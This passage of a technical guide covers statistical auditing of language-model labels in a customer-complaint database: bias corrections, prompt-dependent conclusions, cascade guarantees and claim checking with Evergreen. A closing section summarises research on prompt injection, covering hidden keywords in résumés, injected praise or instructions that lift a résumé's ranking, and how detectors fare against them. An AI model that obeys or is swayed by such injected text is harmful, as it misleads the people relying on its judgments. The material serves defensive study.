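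Here f(x) is the model's answer, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and y is the reviewer's answer. The first part averages the model's answers over all N complaints. The second part, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the model's average error on the n complaints that people checked. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the formula removes the model's bias because the model's averages over the sample and over all complaints estimate the same quantity, so on average they cancel and leave only the human answers.

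Suppose the auditor had drawn one simple random sample of 600 and found 14 false "yes" and 16 false "no" answers. The rectifier would be (14 − 16)/600, or −0.0033. Subtracting it from the model's share of 0.12 would give 0.1233, or 1,233 hazard complaints, with an interval of about ±179. Using only the reviewers' 600 answers would give an interval of about ±263. Without the model, reviewers would have to check about 1,300 complaints to reach ±179, so the model's imperfect answers save about 23 hours of reading.

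The company's actual sample favoured "yes" judgments, so an unweighted rectifier would be wrong. *LUCID* (2026) explains that each error must be weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. The 60 false "yes" answers count four times each, and the nine false "no" answers count 29⅓ times each. The corrected total is 1,200 − 240 + 264 = 1,224, the same as before.

Bad predictions can widen the interval. If the model answered "yes" at random to 12% of complaints, the interval from the formula would grow from ±263 to about ±370. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's answers by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. The best weight is the covariance between the model's and reviewers' answers divided by the variance of the model's answers. For random answers it is zero, which leaves only the reviewers' answers. For the hazard filter it is about 0.77, which would narrow the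 simple random sample's interval to about ±169.

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, gives every row a corrected value instead:

$$\tilde y_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i-g_i).$$

R is 1 if a person checked the row and 0 otherwise, and π is the row's chance of selection. A small statistical model, fitted to other checked rows, produces g by predicting the truth from the language model's answer, the complaint's language and other facts. In the simplest case, g is just the language model's answer. A false "yes" in the sample then gets the value 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, and a false "no" gets 29⅓. These values are meaningless for a single complaint, but they add up to 1,224. Analysts can also use them in a regression, for instance to see whether hazards are more common in certain products.

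Analyses that use a model's labels need correction even when the model is quite accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The errors were related to the factors in the analysis, so more data made the wrong answer look more certain.

Both methods depend on how people chose the checked rows. Egami and colleagues require every row to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the complaints that reviewers picked for their influence on decisions can't replace the random sample. Their method also doesn't cover rows that were unavailable when people drew the sample. A correction calculated from December's complaints may be wrong for March's, when the company may be selling different products.

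Neither method is enough to decide whether to suspend a particular supplier, because with 600 checks among 10,000 complaints, a supplier with 20 complaints would have only about one of them checked.

Analysts used to largely guess how many rows to check. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) noted that no formula showed when these corrections were better than collecting more expert labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) has since derived sample-size formulas for prediction-powered corrections. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the Python package `ppi_py` and the R package `dsl` implement the corrections. Saving the model's probabilities also helps. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping them, rather than only the top answer, can noticeably affect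 how much the analyst learns from the same checks.

### When another prompt gives another conclusion

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Northgate's customers report hazards more often than other suppliers' customers, and the difference is statistically significant with one prompt but not with another. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call wrong conclusions that come from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intended them. The name comes from "p-hacking", in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result.

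Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, using 18 models and several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from human labels.

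The largest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. By the same measure, conclusions chosen at random would be wrong about 62% of the time, so the smallest models were not much better than guessing. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some tasks about political ideology and framing. Missing a real difference was more common than finding one that didn't exist.

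Deliberate manipulation was easy. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, someone could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse a real one in 68% of cases. Baumann and colleagues consider such manipulation almost impossible to detect from the published analysis. A company has better evidence because its usage logs record the runs that an analyst discarded, and a complete judgment table also holds the answers from those runs. The company can discourage manipulation by requiring analysts to fix the model and prompt before they see the results, and to report every version they tried.

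The 31% rate probably overstates the risk for large differences. Errors were most common, at nearly 70%, when the result was close to the significance threshold, where a handful of changed labels can reverse the conclusion. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rate may be lower now, but more accurate models were only somewhat safer. Prompt style explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so a company can't rely on careful prompt writing to solve the problem.

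Human labels helped more. Baumann and colleagues found false differences in about 10% of cases when they used 100 human labels and no model labels, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought false differences down to the intended rate but raised the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. This fits the theory, since a valid confidence interval from a small sample is too wide to detect small differences. The uncorrected analysis finds more of them partly because its intervals are too narrow.

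### How accurate semantic operators are now

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. The hazard filter scores 0.79. Su and colleagues measured much higher scores for filters that make one call per row: 0.94 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.93 for Qwen3-Max. Their experts wrote questions with only one possible interpretation and revised any that another expert found ambiguous. The kettle complaint would probably not have passed that review. Newer models may score higher, but the company would still have to define what it means by a hazard.

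Putting all the rows in one prompt worked about as well for GPT-5 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score to 0.85. In a larger test, GPT-5 remained accurate with fewer than 100 rows per prompt, but its output broke down somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 rows, even though the text was well within the model's limit.

Matching values from two tables was harder. Asking about one pair at a time gave scores of 0.70 to 0.80, and showing the model all the candidates together gave 0.76 to 0.84. A model given only "Jon Moeller" and "Jon R. Moeller" may reject the match, but with the full list it can check that no other name is as similar. On 60 questions that needed two or three semantic operators, the best arrangement Su and colleagues tested got 87% right.

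Scores are lower when matches are rare. Zhao and colleagues used 14 questions, many about images, for which between 0.002% and 14% of the candidates were correct. Calling the open model Gemma 4 on every candidate gave an average F1 of 0.80 against human labels. One question had five correct pairs among 230,400, and a random 10% sample would miss all five 59% of the time. A random audit sample can miss rare matches in the same way, so for very rare events the auditor should also sample heavily from the "no" judgments with the highest probabilities.

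### What a cascade's guarantee covers

In most cascades, a cheap model gives each row a score and two cut-offs decide what happens next. For example, a score below 0.2 might mean "no", a score above 0.8 "yes", and anything between goes to a stronger model. Many systems let the user set an accuracy target and a permitted chance of missing it. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, write the guarantee as

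$$P\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\ge\alpha\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here ŷ is the cascade's answer, y is the stronger model's answer (which may itself be wrong), α is the target and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With α = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, at least 9,000 of the 10,000 answers should match the stronger model's in at least nine runs out of ten.

To choose the cut-offs, the system asks the stronger model about a sample of rows. The four systems in that comparison do this differently:

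| System | Cheap first step | How it sets the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | A small language model | Samples high-scoring rows more often and uses a bell-curve approximation |
| BARGAIN | A small language model | Tests one band of scores at a time, starting with the highest |
| ScaleDoc | A small network that it trains for each query | Samples every band and smooths the results |
| Task Cascade | Small models that may answer simpler questions about part of the text | Picks cut-offs that worked on a development sample, with no separate check |

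LOTUS's approximation is reliable only for large samples. In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) tested SUPG, the method LOTUS builds on. They permitted a failure rate of 10%, but in some cases SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time.

Zeighami and colleagues designed BARGAIN to give a guarantee that also holds for small samples. Its test works like a series of bets that the cheap model agrees with the stronger one more than 90% of the time. Suppose the stake starts at €1, grows by a tenth with each agreement and falls to a tenth of its value with each disagreement. If the true rate of agreement is 90% or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching €10. BARGAIN therefore accepts a band of scores when the stake reaches €10. In this example, that takes 25 agreements in a row, or 49 if there is one disagreement.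 BARGAIN adjusts the size of its bets as results come in.

None of this mathematics covers the stronger model's own mistakes. *Semantic Operators* (2024), which describes LOTUS, states its guarantees relative to a "gold algorithm", which for a filter means asking the stronger model about every row. Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, treat the stronger model's answers as the truth and call this the standard convention. Their system runs 1.6 to 2 times faster than the best earlier method and, measured against those answers, meets a 90% target on 95% of queries. The clustering method of Hou and colleagues also bounds its error relative to the model's output. If the stronger model is right about 95% of complaints and a cascade matches it on 90%, the cascade could be right about as few as 85%.

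An accuracy target can also be too easy to meet. If the stronger model answers "yes" to 12% of complaints, a cascade that answers "no" to everything matches it 88% of the time. For any question with fewer than 10% "yes" answers, that useless cascade would meet a 90% target. Zhao and colleagues saw this effect in BARGAIN's accuracy mode, which had an average F1 of 0.47 on their rare matches. Targets for precision and recall avoid the problem in principle, and both LOTUS and BARGAIN support them. But with both targets set to 0.9, LOTUS still had an average F1 of only 0.49 against human labels.

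A guarantee for each step doesn't guarantee the final result. *When Plans Change Answers* (2026) notes that LOTUS's guarantees apply to one operator at a time and that some newer systems set no accuracy target for the output. If rows must pass through three steps, each with 90% agreement and independent errors, about 73% of them would match at every step.

If a company sets the cut-offs using reviewers' answers instead of the stronger model's, it can get a guarantee about correctness for the rows that the cheap model decides. The rows that go to the stronger model would still need an audit sample, which is another reason to keep the `decided_by` column.

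### Why a wrong answer can pass every automated test

Deequ, an open-source library from Amazon, lets engineers write tests for tables much as programmers write tests for code. A test might require every complaint to have exactly one judgment, every answer to be "yes" or "no", and every probability to lie between 0 and 1. Deequ can also compare a figure with its past values and flag an unusual change.

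SPADE, a research system from 2024, creates tests for the output of language models. It starts with developers' edits to a prompt, because someone who adds "answer in one word" has probably seen answers that were too long. It turns these edits into possible tests, then uses labelled examples to choose a small set that catches most bad outputs and rejects few good ones.

| Fault in the hazard judgments | Would a test catch it? |
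|---|---|
| The model answers "Possibly" | Yes, because the answer isn't on the allowed list |
| 400 calls fail | Yes, because answers are missing |
| The query runs twice | Yes, because complaint numbers repeat |
| The share of "yes" answers jumps from 12% to 30% | Yes, if the test compares runs |
| The model answers "no" about a smoking toaster | No |
| Half of the Spanish "yes" judgments are wrong | No |

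All 504 wrong judgments could pass automated tests, because each is a valid answer to an existing complaint with a plausible probability, and together they produce a plausible total. In the humanities grants case, a length test would have flagged ChatGPT's overlong answer about plastics but not a short wrong answer. SPADE allows tests that use a second model to check the first, but the second model's judgments also need auditing. Automated tests are still worth running on every row because they need few resources and find broken pipelines within minutes, while reviewers can read only a sample.

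### Comparing judgments before and after a change

When the company replays its stored complaints with a new model or prompt, it should compare the old and new answers row by row. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | New version: yes | New version: no |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: yes | 1,020 | 180 |
| Old version: no | 130 | 8,670 |

The total falls by only 50, from 1,200 to 1,150, but 310 complaints have a different answer. Some of these differences may be random, so the company should also run the old version a second time. If 90 answers change between the two runs of the old version, a good part of the 310 is probably ordinary variation.

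Only the 310 changed answers can make one version more accurate than the other, since the two are right or wrong together on the rest. Reviewers therefore read a random 100 of the 180 answers that changed from "yes" to "no" and a random 100 of the 130 that changed from "no" to "yes", without knowing which version gave which answer. Suppose the new version is right about 70 of the first 100 and about 60 of the second. It then gives an estimated 180 × (0.70 − 0.30) + 130 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 98 fewer wrong answers than the old version, with a 95% interval of about 73 to 123.

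This takes under seven hours of reading. Auditing each version on its own set of 600 new complaints would take 40 hours and leave an uncertainty of about ±250 in the difference, so an improvement of 98 could easily go unnoticed.

The company can also reuse the reviewers' answers for the 600 complaints in its audit to estimate the new version's precision and recall, because those answers don't depend on the model. This works as long as the calculation accounts for each complaint's original chance of selection and the company hasn't changed its definition of a hazard. It doesn't work if somebody used those complaints to improve the prompt, since the new version would then do better on them than on others.

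Results can improve overall but get worse for one group, so the auditor should repeat the comparison for each language. The auditor should also check the cut-off, because a score of 0.5 from one model may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Before the new version takes effect, someone should read the complaints behind every suspension it would add or remove.

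## Checking written summaries against the rows they summarise

A reviewer can check a model judgment by reading one complaint, but a semantic aggregate draws on many complaints at once. Suppose the company's dashboard also shows this summary, which a model wrote from all 10,000 complaints:

> Most complaints are about late delivery. Some customers report kettles that overheat, but no complaint mentions a fire. Northgate has the most hazard complaints of any supplier.

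Lineage would link a summary of 10,000 rows to all of them, which is correct but doesn't help a reviewer. *Evergreen* describes a system that splits such a summary into separate claims and checks each one with a query over the original rows.

### Types of claim

A model first splits each sentence into claims. It then replaces vague references such as "they" with full names so that each claim makes sense on its own. Evergreen's developers found several common types of claim in summaries from real use at Snowflake. In the formulas below, R is the set of complaints, G is the set of complaints about one supplier, and φ(t) means that complaint t fits the description.

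| Type | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Some | Some customers report a kettle that overheats | $\exists t \in R : \varphi(t)$ |
| All | No complaint mentions a fire | $\forall t \in R : \varphi(t)$ |
| At least k | At least 20 customers were injured | $\exists_{\ge 20}\, t \in R : \varphi(t)$ |
| Proportion | Most complaints are about late delivery | $\exists_{>0.5}\, t \in R : \varphi(t)$ |
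| Rank | Northgate has the most hazard complaints | $\text{rank}(\text{Northgate}) = 1$ |
| Nested | Every supplier has at least two complaints about late delivery | $\forall G\; \exists_{\ge 2}\, t \in G : \varphi(t)$ |

The claim about fires is an "all" claim because every complaint has to fit the description "does not mention a fire".

Checking a vague word requires giving it a number. In the tests, the developers counted a problem as "common" if at least 10% of customers mentioned it, and took "a handful" to mean five. These choices can change the result. If 8% of complaints mention damaged packaging, "damaged packaging is a common problem" is false at a 10% threshold but true at 5%. The company should therefore show its thresholds next to the summary.

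### Turning a claim into a query

A model then translates each claim into a query. For the nested claim in the table, the query might look like this in Evergreen's Python notation, assuming that each complaint already has its supplier's name beside it:

```python
complaints.map(
    prompt("Identify whether the {complaint_text} is about late delivery",
           bool).alias("late")
).aggregate(
    [count_if(col("late")).alias("late_count")],
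    group_by=[col("supplier")]
).aggregate(
    [bool_and(col("late_count") >= 2).alias("every_supplier")]
).check(col("every_supplier")).collect()
```

In the `map` step, a model answers a question about each complaint. The next step counts the "yes" answers for each supplier, and `bool_and` tests whether every count is at least two. The database does this counting and comparing without calling a model. *CEDAR* (Jayasekara and Trummer) also uses models to turn claims into SQL, but it checks claims against structured data, so it could check the claim about late delivery only if a column already recorded which complaints were about late delivery.

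### Stopping early

Many claims can be checked without an answer for every row. Evergreen can confirm "some customers report a kettle that overheats" as soon as it finds one such complaint, and can reject "no complaint mentions a fire" as soon as it finds one that does. Counts can settle a claim early too. Suppose Northgate has 60 complaints and the claim is that at least 20 of them mention heat. If only four of the first 45 do, the remaining 15 can bring the total to 19 at most, so the claim is false.

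Evergreen can sort the complaints by relevance to reach the useful rows sooner. A model writes a search phrase, a list of words that relevant complaints probably contain and a list of words they probably don't. Evergreen then ranks the complaints using embeddings and these words, and starts checking from the top. This takes almost no time compared with asking a model about each complaint.

In a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, checking a claim typically cost 9.5 times as much without early stopping. Part of the difference came from sorting and sampling, which are useful only if the system can stop early.

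### Looking after every row

Early stopping saves much less when a claim is about a large share of the rows. To be certain that most of the 10,000 complaints are about late delivery, Evergreen would have to find 5,001 that are. A random sample could settle the question much sooner, but the usual 95% confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. If exactly half the complaints are about late delivery, an analyst who calculates the interval at ten evenly spaced points as the sample grows has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one that excludes 50%.

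More looks make this worse. *Always Valid Inference* calls ordinary intervals "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while watching the data arrive, and *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the rate of false alarms approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each row, with a guarantee that covers all of them together:

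$$\Pr\bigl(\mu\in[L_s,U_s]\ \text{for every } s\ge 1\bigr)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

Here μ is the true share of rows that fit, L and U are the ends of the interval after s rows, and α is the permitted risk, which was 5% in Evergreen's tests. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with no effect and tested for one after every ten respondents, up to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while tests designed for repeated looks kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

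Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, give a simple way to build one. The system starts by giving the same weight to every possible number of late-delivery complaints, from 0 to 10,000. After each complaint, it raises the weights of the numbers that fit the answers so far and lowers the others, using Bayes' rule. The interval contains every number n for which

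$$\frac{\text{starting weight of } n}{\text{current weight of } n} < \frac{1}{\alpha} = 20.$$

This ratio, when computed for the true number, behaves like the stake in BARGAIN's bets, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

Suppose 15 of the first 20 complaints are about late delivery. The usual interval runs from 56% to 94%, which excludes half. But the ratio for 5,000 late-delivery complaints is only about 3, so the confidence sequence still includes that count. If 30 of the first 40 are about late delivery, the ratio is about 32, and the system can confirm that most complaints are about late delivery. Allowing a check after every row requires some extra reading, but 40 complaints is still far fewer than 5,001. Evergreen uses a related method from the same two statisticians' *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

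When a claim requires Evergreen to estimate a share for each of 40 suppliers, any of those estimates could be wrong. Evergreen therefore divides the 5% error limit equally, allowing 0.125% for each supplier. The limit applies to one query, however, so a summary with 20 claims could still have one wrong result on average from sampling alone.

### Why the order must be random

The complaints are fixed, so all the probabilities in the calculation come from the order in which the system reads them, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain. If the table is in date order and begins during a courier strike, the first 40 complaints might all be about late delivery even if only a fifth of all the complaints are. Evergreen therefore shuffles the rows before sampling them. If the query groups complaints by supplier, Evergreen shuffles the suppliers, and it also shuffles the complaints within each supplier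 if it needs to estimate a figure for that supplier.

Rows sorted by relevance aren't representative, so Evergreen can't sort and sample in the same step. It sorts for "some" claims and for "at least k" claims with a small k, because a few good examples can confirm them. For most other claims, it shuffles the rows. This rule assumes that the claim is probably true. If the claim is that some customers reported an overheating kettle and none did, Evergreen will look through all 10,000 complaints.

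### The rows behind each result

With each result, Evergreen gives citations, which are the rows that justify it. They come from an extension of provenance polynomials by Grädel and Tannen (2017), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*. Each fact p gets a paired variable p̄ for its negation, and their product is zero:

$$p\cdot\bar p=0.$$

For example, p₁ could stand for "complaint 1 mentions a fire" and p̄₁ for "complaint 1 does not mention a fire". No explanation can use both. Addition still represents alternatives and multiplication still represents facts used together, so with three complaints the formulas are

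$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Some complaint mentions a fire:}\quad & p_1+p_2+p_3\\
\text{No complaint mentions a fire:}\quad & \bar p_1\cdot\bar p_2\cdot\bar p_3
\end{aligned}
$$

The system replaces any variable whose fact is false with 0. If only complaint 2 mentions a fire, the first formula becomes 0 + p₂ + 0 = p₂, so complaint 2 alone is enough evidence for the "some" claim. The second formula becomes 0, which shows that the "none" claim is false but doesn't explain why. Evergreen therefore explains a false claim by citing the evidence for its negation, which in this case is complaint 2. If no complaint mentions a fire, the evidence for the "none" claim must include all three complaints, because any one left out could have mentioned a fire.

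An auditor who hasn't yet decided what the complaints mention can keep both variables in each pair. Multiplying the two formulas above then gives zero, because every term contains some p and the matching p̄. Zero is correct, since no set of complaints could make both claims true. *Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings* (2026) also defines paired versions of simpler forms of provenance, but notes that lineage doesn't fit the scheme neatly.

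Evergreen returns only one explanation, even if there are many:

| Claim | Citations if true | Citations if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some | One complaint that fits | Every complaint |
| All | Every complaint | One exception |
| At least k | k complaints that fit | Every complaint |
| Exactly k | Every complaint | Every complaint |

The rules for a proportion are the same as for a count. For a rank, the citations compare the supplier with each of its competitors. When Evergreen stops early because of a sample, it cites only the rows it read.

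Checking a strict "none" claim reliably means sampling nearly every row. If exactly one of the 10,000 complaints mentions a fire, a random sample of s complaints will miss it with probability 1 − s/10,000. Reducing that risk to 5% takes a sample of at least 9,500. Evergreen needs far fewer rows because it allows exceptions. In the tests, it confirmed an "all" claim once the sample gave 95% confidence that at least 95% of the rows satisfied the claim. In a large table, this takes at least 59 rows without an exception, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

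With these settings, Evergreen could confirm "no complaint mentions a fire" even when nearly 500 complaints mention one. If 40 did, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about two thirds of the time. Evergreen needs stronger evidence to reject the claim that some complaint mentions a fire, because it must establish that the number of such complaints is below one. The standard of proof therefore depends on how the model phrased the query, even though the two questions are the same. For claims about fires or injuries, the company should turn off sampling and pay to check every row.

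Reading every row creates a different problem, because the uncertainty about each row accumulates. Grädel and Tannen show how to calculate a confidence from these formulas by multiplying the values for facts used together and taking the highest value among alternatives. If a supplier has 200 complaints and the model is 99% confident that each one doesn't mention a fire, the confidence in the "none" claim is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A "some" claim gets the confidence of its strongest example, but Evergreen cites the first example it finds, which could be a borderline one like the warm kettle.

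### How well Evergreen performed

The first version of *Evergreen*, from April 2026, tested 16 claims about three sets of 1,600 to 1,800 restaurant reviews each. Half the claims were true. The developers compared Evergreen with a model acting as judge, which read as many reviews as fitted into its prompt, and with an agent that could search for relevant reviews. A later version doubled the number of claims and added three sets of customer service conversations. All the results below are for Claude Opus 4.6, with average cost and time per claim. F1 measures how well each system found the false claims.

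| System | F1, 16 claims | Cost | Time | F1, 32 claims | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evergreen | 1.00 | $3.71 | 166 s | 0.94 | $5.05 | 261 s |
| Evergreen without its optimisations | 1.00 | $12.05 | 661 s | 0.94 | $15.88 | 331 s |
| Model as judge | 0.82 | $1.00 | 91 s | 0.81 | $0.95 | 47 s |
| Retrieval agent | 0.93 | $3.76 | 263 s | 0.72 | $2.61 | 220 s |

On the first 16 claims, the optimisations made Evergreen 3.2 times cheaper and 4.0 times faster. With 32 claims, it was 3.1 times cheaper but only 1.3 times faster. The developers warn that times also depend on how busy the model service is.

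The judge missed evidence that didn't fit into its prompt, such as a review praising one restaurant's chicken salad. The retrieval agent could find such reviews, but it had trouble with counts and rankings because it estimated them from only the reviews it retrieved. Evergreen also worked fairly well with cheap models. In the first test, it scored 0.89 with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, at about two cents a claim. It scored higher than the judge did with Opus and cost a 48th as much.

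The perfect score is weak evidence because there were only 16 claims. A checker that is right 83% of the time would get 16 out of 16 about one time in 20. With 32 claims, Evergreen found all 16 false ones but also rejected two true ones. Close rankings and exact counts were difficult even for Opus.

The correct answers in the first test also came from models. Three models voted on each row, including Opus 4.6, which then got the perfect score. For the later version, the developers used three newer models from different companies. One developer also labelled 104 of the row-level answers without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on 102. This makes the later results more convincing, but the check is still limited because it relied on one person who helped build the system.

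All six developers list Snowflake as an employer or affiliation, and Snowflake sells the function that wrote the summaries. Snowflake's *Smarter AI Queries* (2026) promotes the first result as "perfect classification accuracy". The developers have published their code, so other researchers can test it on new claims.

### Errors that the checker shares

Evergreen uses a model to answer a question about each row, so it can repeat mistakes in the summary it checks. Suppose a summary claims that at least 180 Spanish-speaking customers reported hazards. The hazard filter returned "yes" for about 200 complaints in Spanish, so a checker that used the same model and question would confirm the claim, although about half of those answers were wrong. The 5% risk in a confidence sequence covers only sampling error, not the model's wrong answers. The company would need an audit sample to correct the count.

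A "some" claim is especially easy to get wrong, because one false "yes" is enough to confirm it. In the first test, weaker models confirmed that reviewers had enjoyed a restaurant's bacon fries after finding a review that praised its bacon and its fries separately. If a model wrongly answers "yes" for one complaint in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of finding a false example among 200 complaints and is almost certain to find one among 10,000. Sorting by relevance may make this more likely, because it puts the complaints that most resemble the claim first.

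Reading more rows can make Evergreen less accurate. One true claim was that no review mentioned vegan options. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly accepted this claim after reading a sample of the reviews, but when it read all of them, it wrongly found an exception and rejected the claim. The model was right on the sample partly because it had fewer chances to make a mistake.

Checking with a different model would avoid some shared errors, but different models can still misread the same text. Citations help less when there are many to read. A reviewer can read the one complaint behind a "some" claim in two minutes, but a "none" claim about the whole table has up to 10,000 citations. Citations can also be wrong. In the later test, 94% of Evergreen's citations matched the reference answers with Opus 4.6, and 82% with Haiku.

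The translation into a query can also be wrong. The query for "every supplier has at least two complaints about late delivery" looks correct but would ignore suppliers with no complaints, because it groups rows from the complaints table and those suppliers have no rows there. It could therefore confirm a false claim. The developers read the model's queries for all 32 claims and found each one equivalent to a query written by hand. But they had given the model definitions of vague words, and each claim was about a single set of reviews or conversations.

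Claims about whole databases seem harder to check. *ClaimDB* (2026) tested 30 models on claims about 80 real databases, and more than half of the models scored below 55% accuracy. The models were also poor at recognising when there wasn't enough data to judge a claim. The company should therefore have an analyst read the query behind any important claim. A query is usually a few lines long, so this is much less work than reading the complaints.

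Some statements don't fit any of Evergreen's types. "Customers are angry because of the new packaging" claims a cause, which counting complaints that mention packaging can't establish. A summary can also mislead even if every claim in it is true, for example by leaving out 30 complaints about smoking toasters. In a separate test that Snowflake describes, a leading coding agent analysed invented sales records and 10,000 customer reviews in which researchers had hidden known patterns. It recovered only 26% of what they were looking for, partly because it merged separate events and described generic groups of customers. Evergreen can check only the claims a summary contains, so the company also needs its own list of subjects, such as fires and injuries, to count every time.

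## Detecting text written to steer the model

The mistakes in the audit sample were accidents, but some people who write complaints want a particular answer. One of Northgate's rivals would like the model to find hazards, and a customer hoping for a refund might exaggerate one. Both can write text that the model reads.

### Instructions, hidden keywords and persuasion

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form and a badly written program runs it as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this by marking the typed text as data, which works because SQL has a fixed grammar. Language models have no reliable way to separate instructions from data, as *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains. The hazard question and the complaint reach the model as one run of words, so the model may obey text it was supposed to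 judge. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) therefore advises treating any database that other people can modify as an unsafe source of text for a model.

Text can steer a model without containing an instruction. It can add false facts, such as skills that a job applicant doesn't have, or just be persuasive. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 models as graders of maths solutions, and all of them tended to give wrong solutions higher marks when they included persuasive language. The increase was at most 4.2% for GPT-4o, the most resistant model. A shift that small would matter mainly for borderline complaints like the one about the kettle.

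Searching for persuasive language probably won't find the text that misleads a model most. In a test of models that judged answers to questions about images, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found no relation between how much persuasive rhetoric an explanation contained and how badly it misled the judge.

### Evidence from résumés

The best evidence of how people try to steer models in practice comes from job applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that a program could extract but a reader couldn't see. More than 90% of these hidden texts were extra keywords and qualifications rather than instructions.

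The practice is older than screening by language models, because hidden keywords also fool simple search software. In the longer-running of the two collections, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. These are figures for attempts, and nobody knows how many helped the applicant. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2025 incident in which authors used prompt injection to manipulate the peer review of research papers.

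They then tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 had hidden text:

| Detector | Found, out of 100 | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 58% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 46% |
| DataSentinel | 87 | 0.9% |

DataSentinel found most of the hidden text only because it raised a warning about nearly every résumé. The other two existing detectors look for instructions, but a hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one. The researchers' two detectors look for differences between the text a program extracts and what appears on the page, and about 86% and 93% of their warnings were correct. The table is a little unfair to the other detectors because it uses 100 test cases that both of the researchers' detectors had already found. Their approach would suit repair reports that customers attach as PDFs, but not complaints typed into a plain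 web form, which have no page to compare with the text.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how well such text works. They asked two models to rank ten invented résumés, then added either one sentence of praise or one instruction to a single résumé. The table shows the average number of places it gained:

| Model | Ten equal candidates: praise | Ten equal candidates: instruction | Less experienced candidate: praise | Less experienced candidate: instruction |
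|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

With ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so a gain of 4.2 places moves a résumé nearly to the top. The less experienced candidates had five years' experience, while half the others in the pool had ten. A gain of 6.5 places could move one of them from eighth to first or second.

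The advantage faded as more candidates used the same trick, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it nearly disappeared once about 80% did, because a ranking has only one first place. The hazard filter has no such limit, so if the rivals of 50 suppliers all filed steered complaints, the company could end up suspending all 50.

### Giving each source a trust level

Provenance can show which results depend on sources the company has little reason to trust, though it can't show whether a complaint is honest. Green and colleagues developed provenance polynomials partly to identify such results, because they were building a system in which organisations exchanged data and needed rules about whose data to accept. *Querying Data Provenance* (Karvounarakis, Ives and Tannen, 2010) describes a simple version of this check, in which each input row is either trusted or not.

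A version with levels carries more information. Suppose complaints from verified buyers have level 2, complaints from an anonymous form have level 1, and rejected rows have level 0. A result that needs several rows together is only as trustworthy as the weakest of them, while a result with alternative derivations can rely on the best one:

$$a\cdot b=\min(a,b),\qquad a+b=\max(a,b).$$

These operations obey the semiring laws, with level 0 as the zero and level 2 as the one. They reverse the earlier rules for security levels. ProvSQL's *Semiring Evaluation* describes a function, `sr_maxmin`, that applies them to any ordered list of labels.

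In the earlier example, complaints c1 and c2 support supplier A's place on the hazard list, and c3 supports B's. Suppose c1 and c2 come from verified buyers, c3 comes from the anonymous form, and everything else has level 2. The polynomials then give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & s_1\cdot v\cdot(c_1m_1+c_2m_2)=\min\bigl(2,\,2,\,\max(2,2)\bigr)=2,\\
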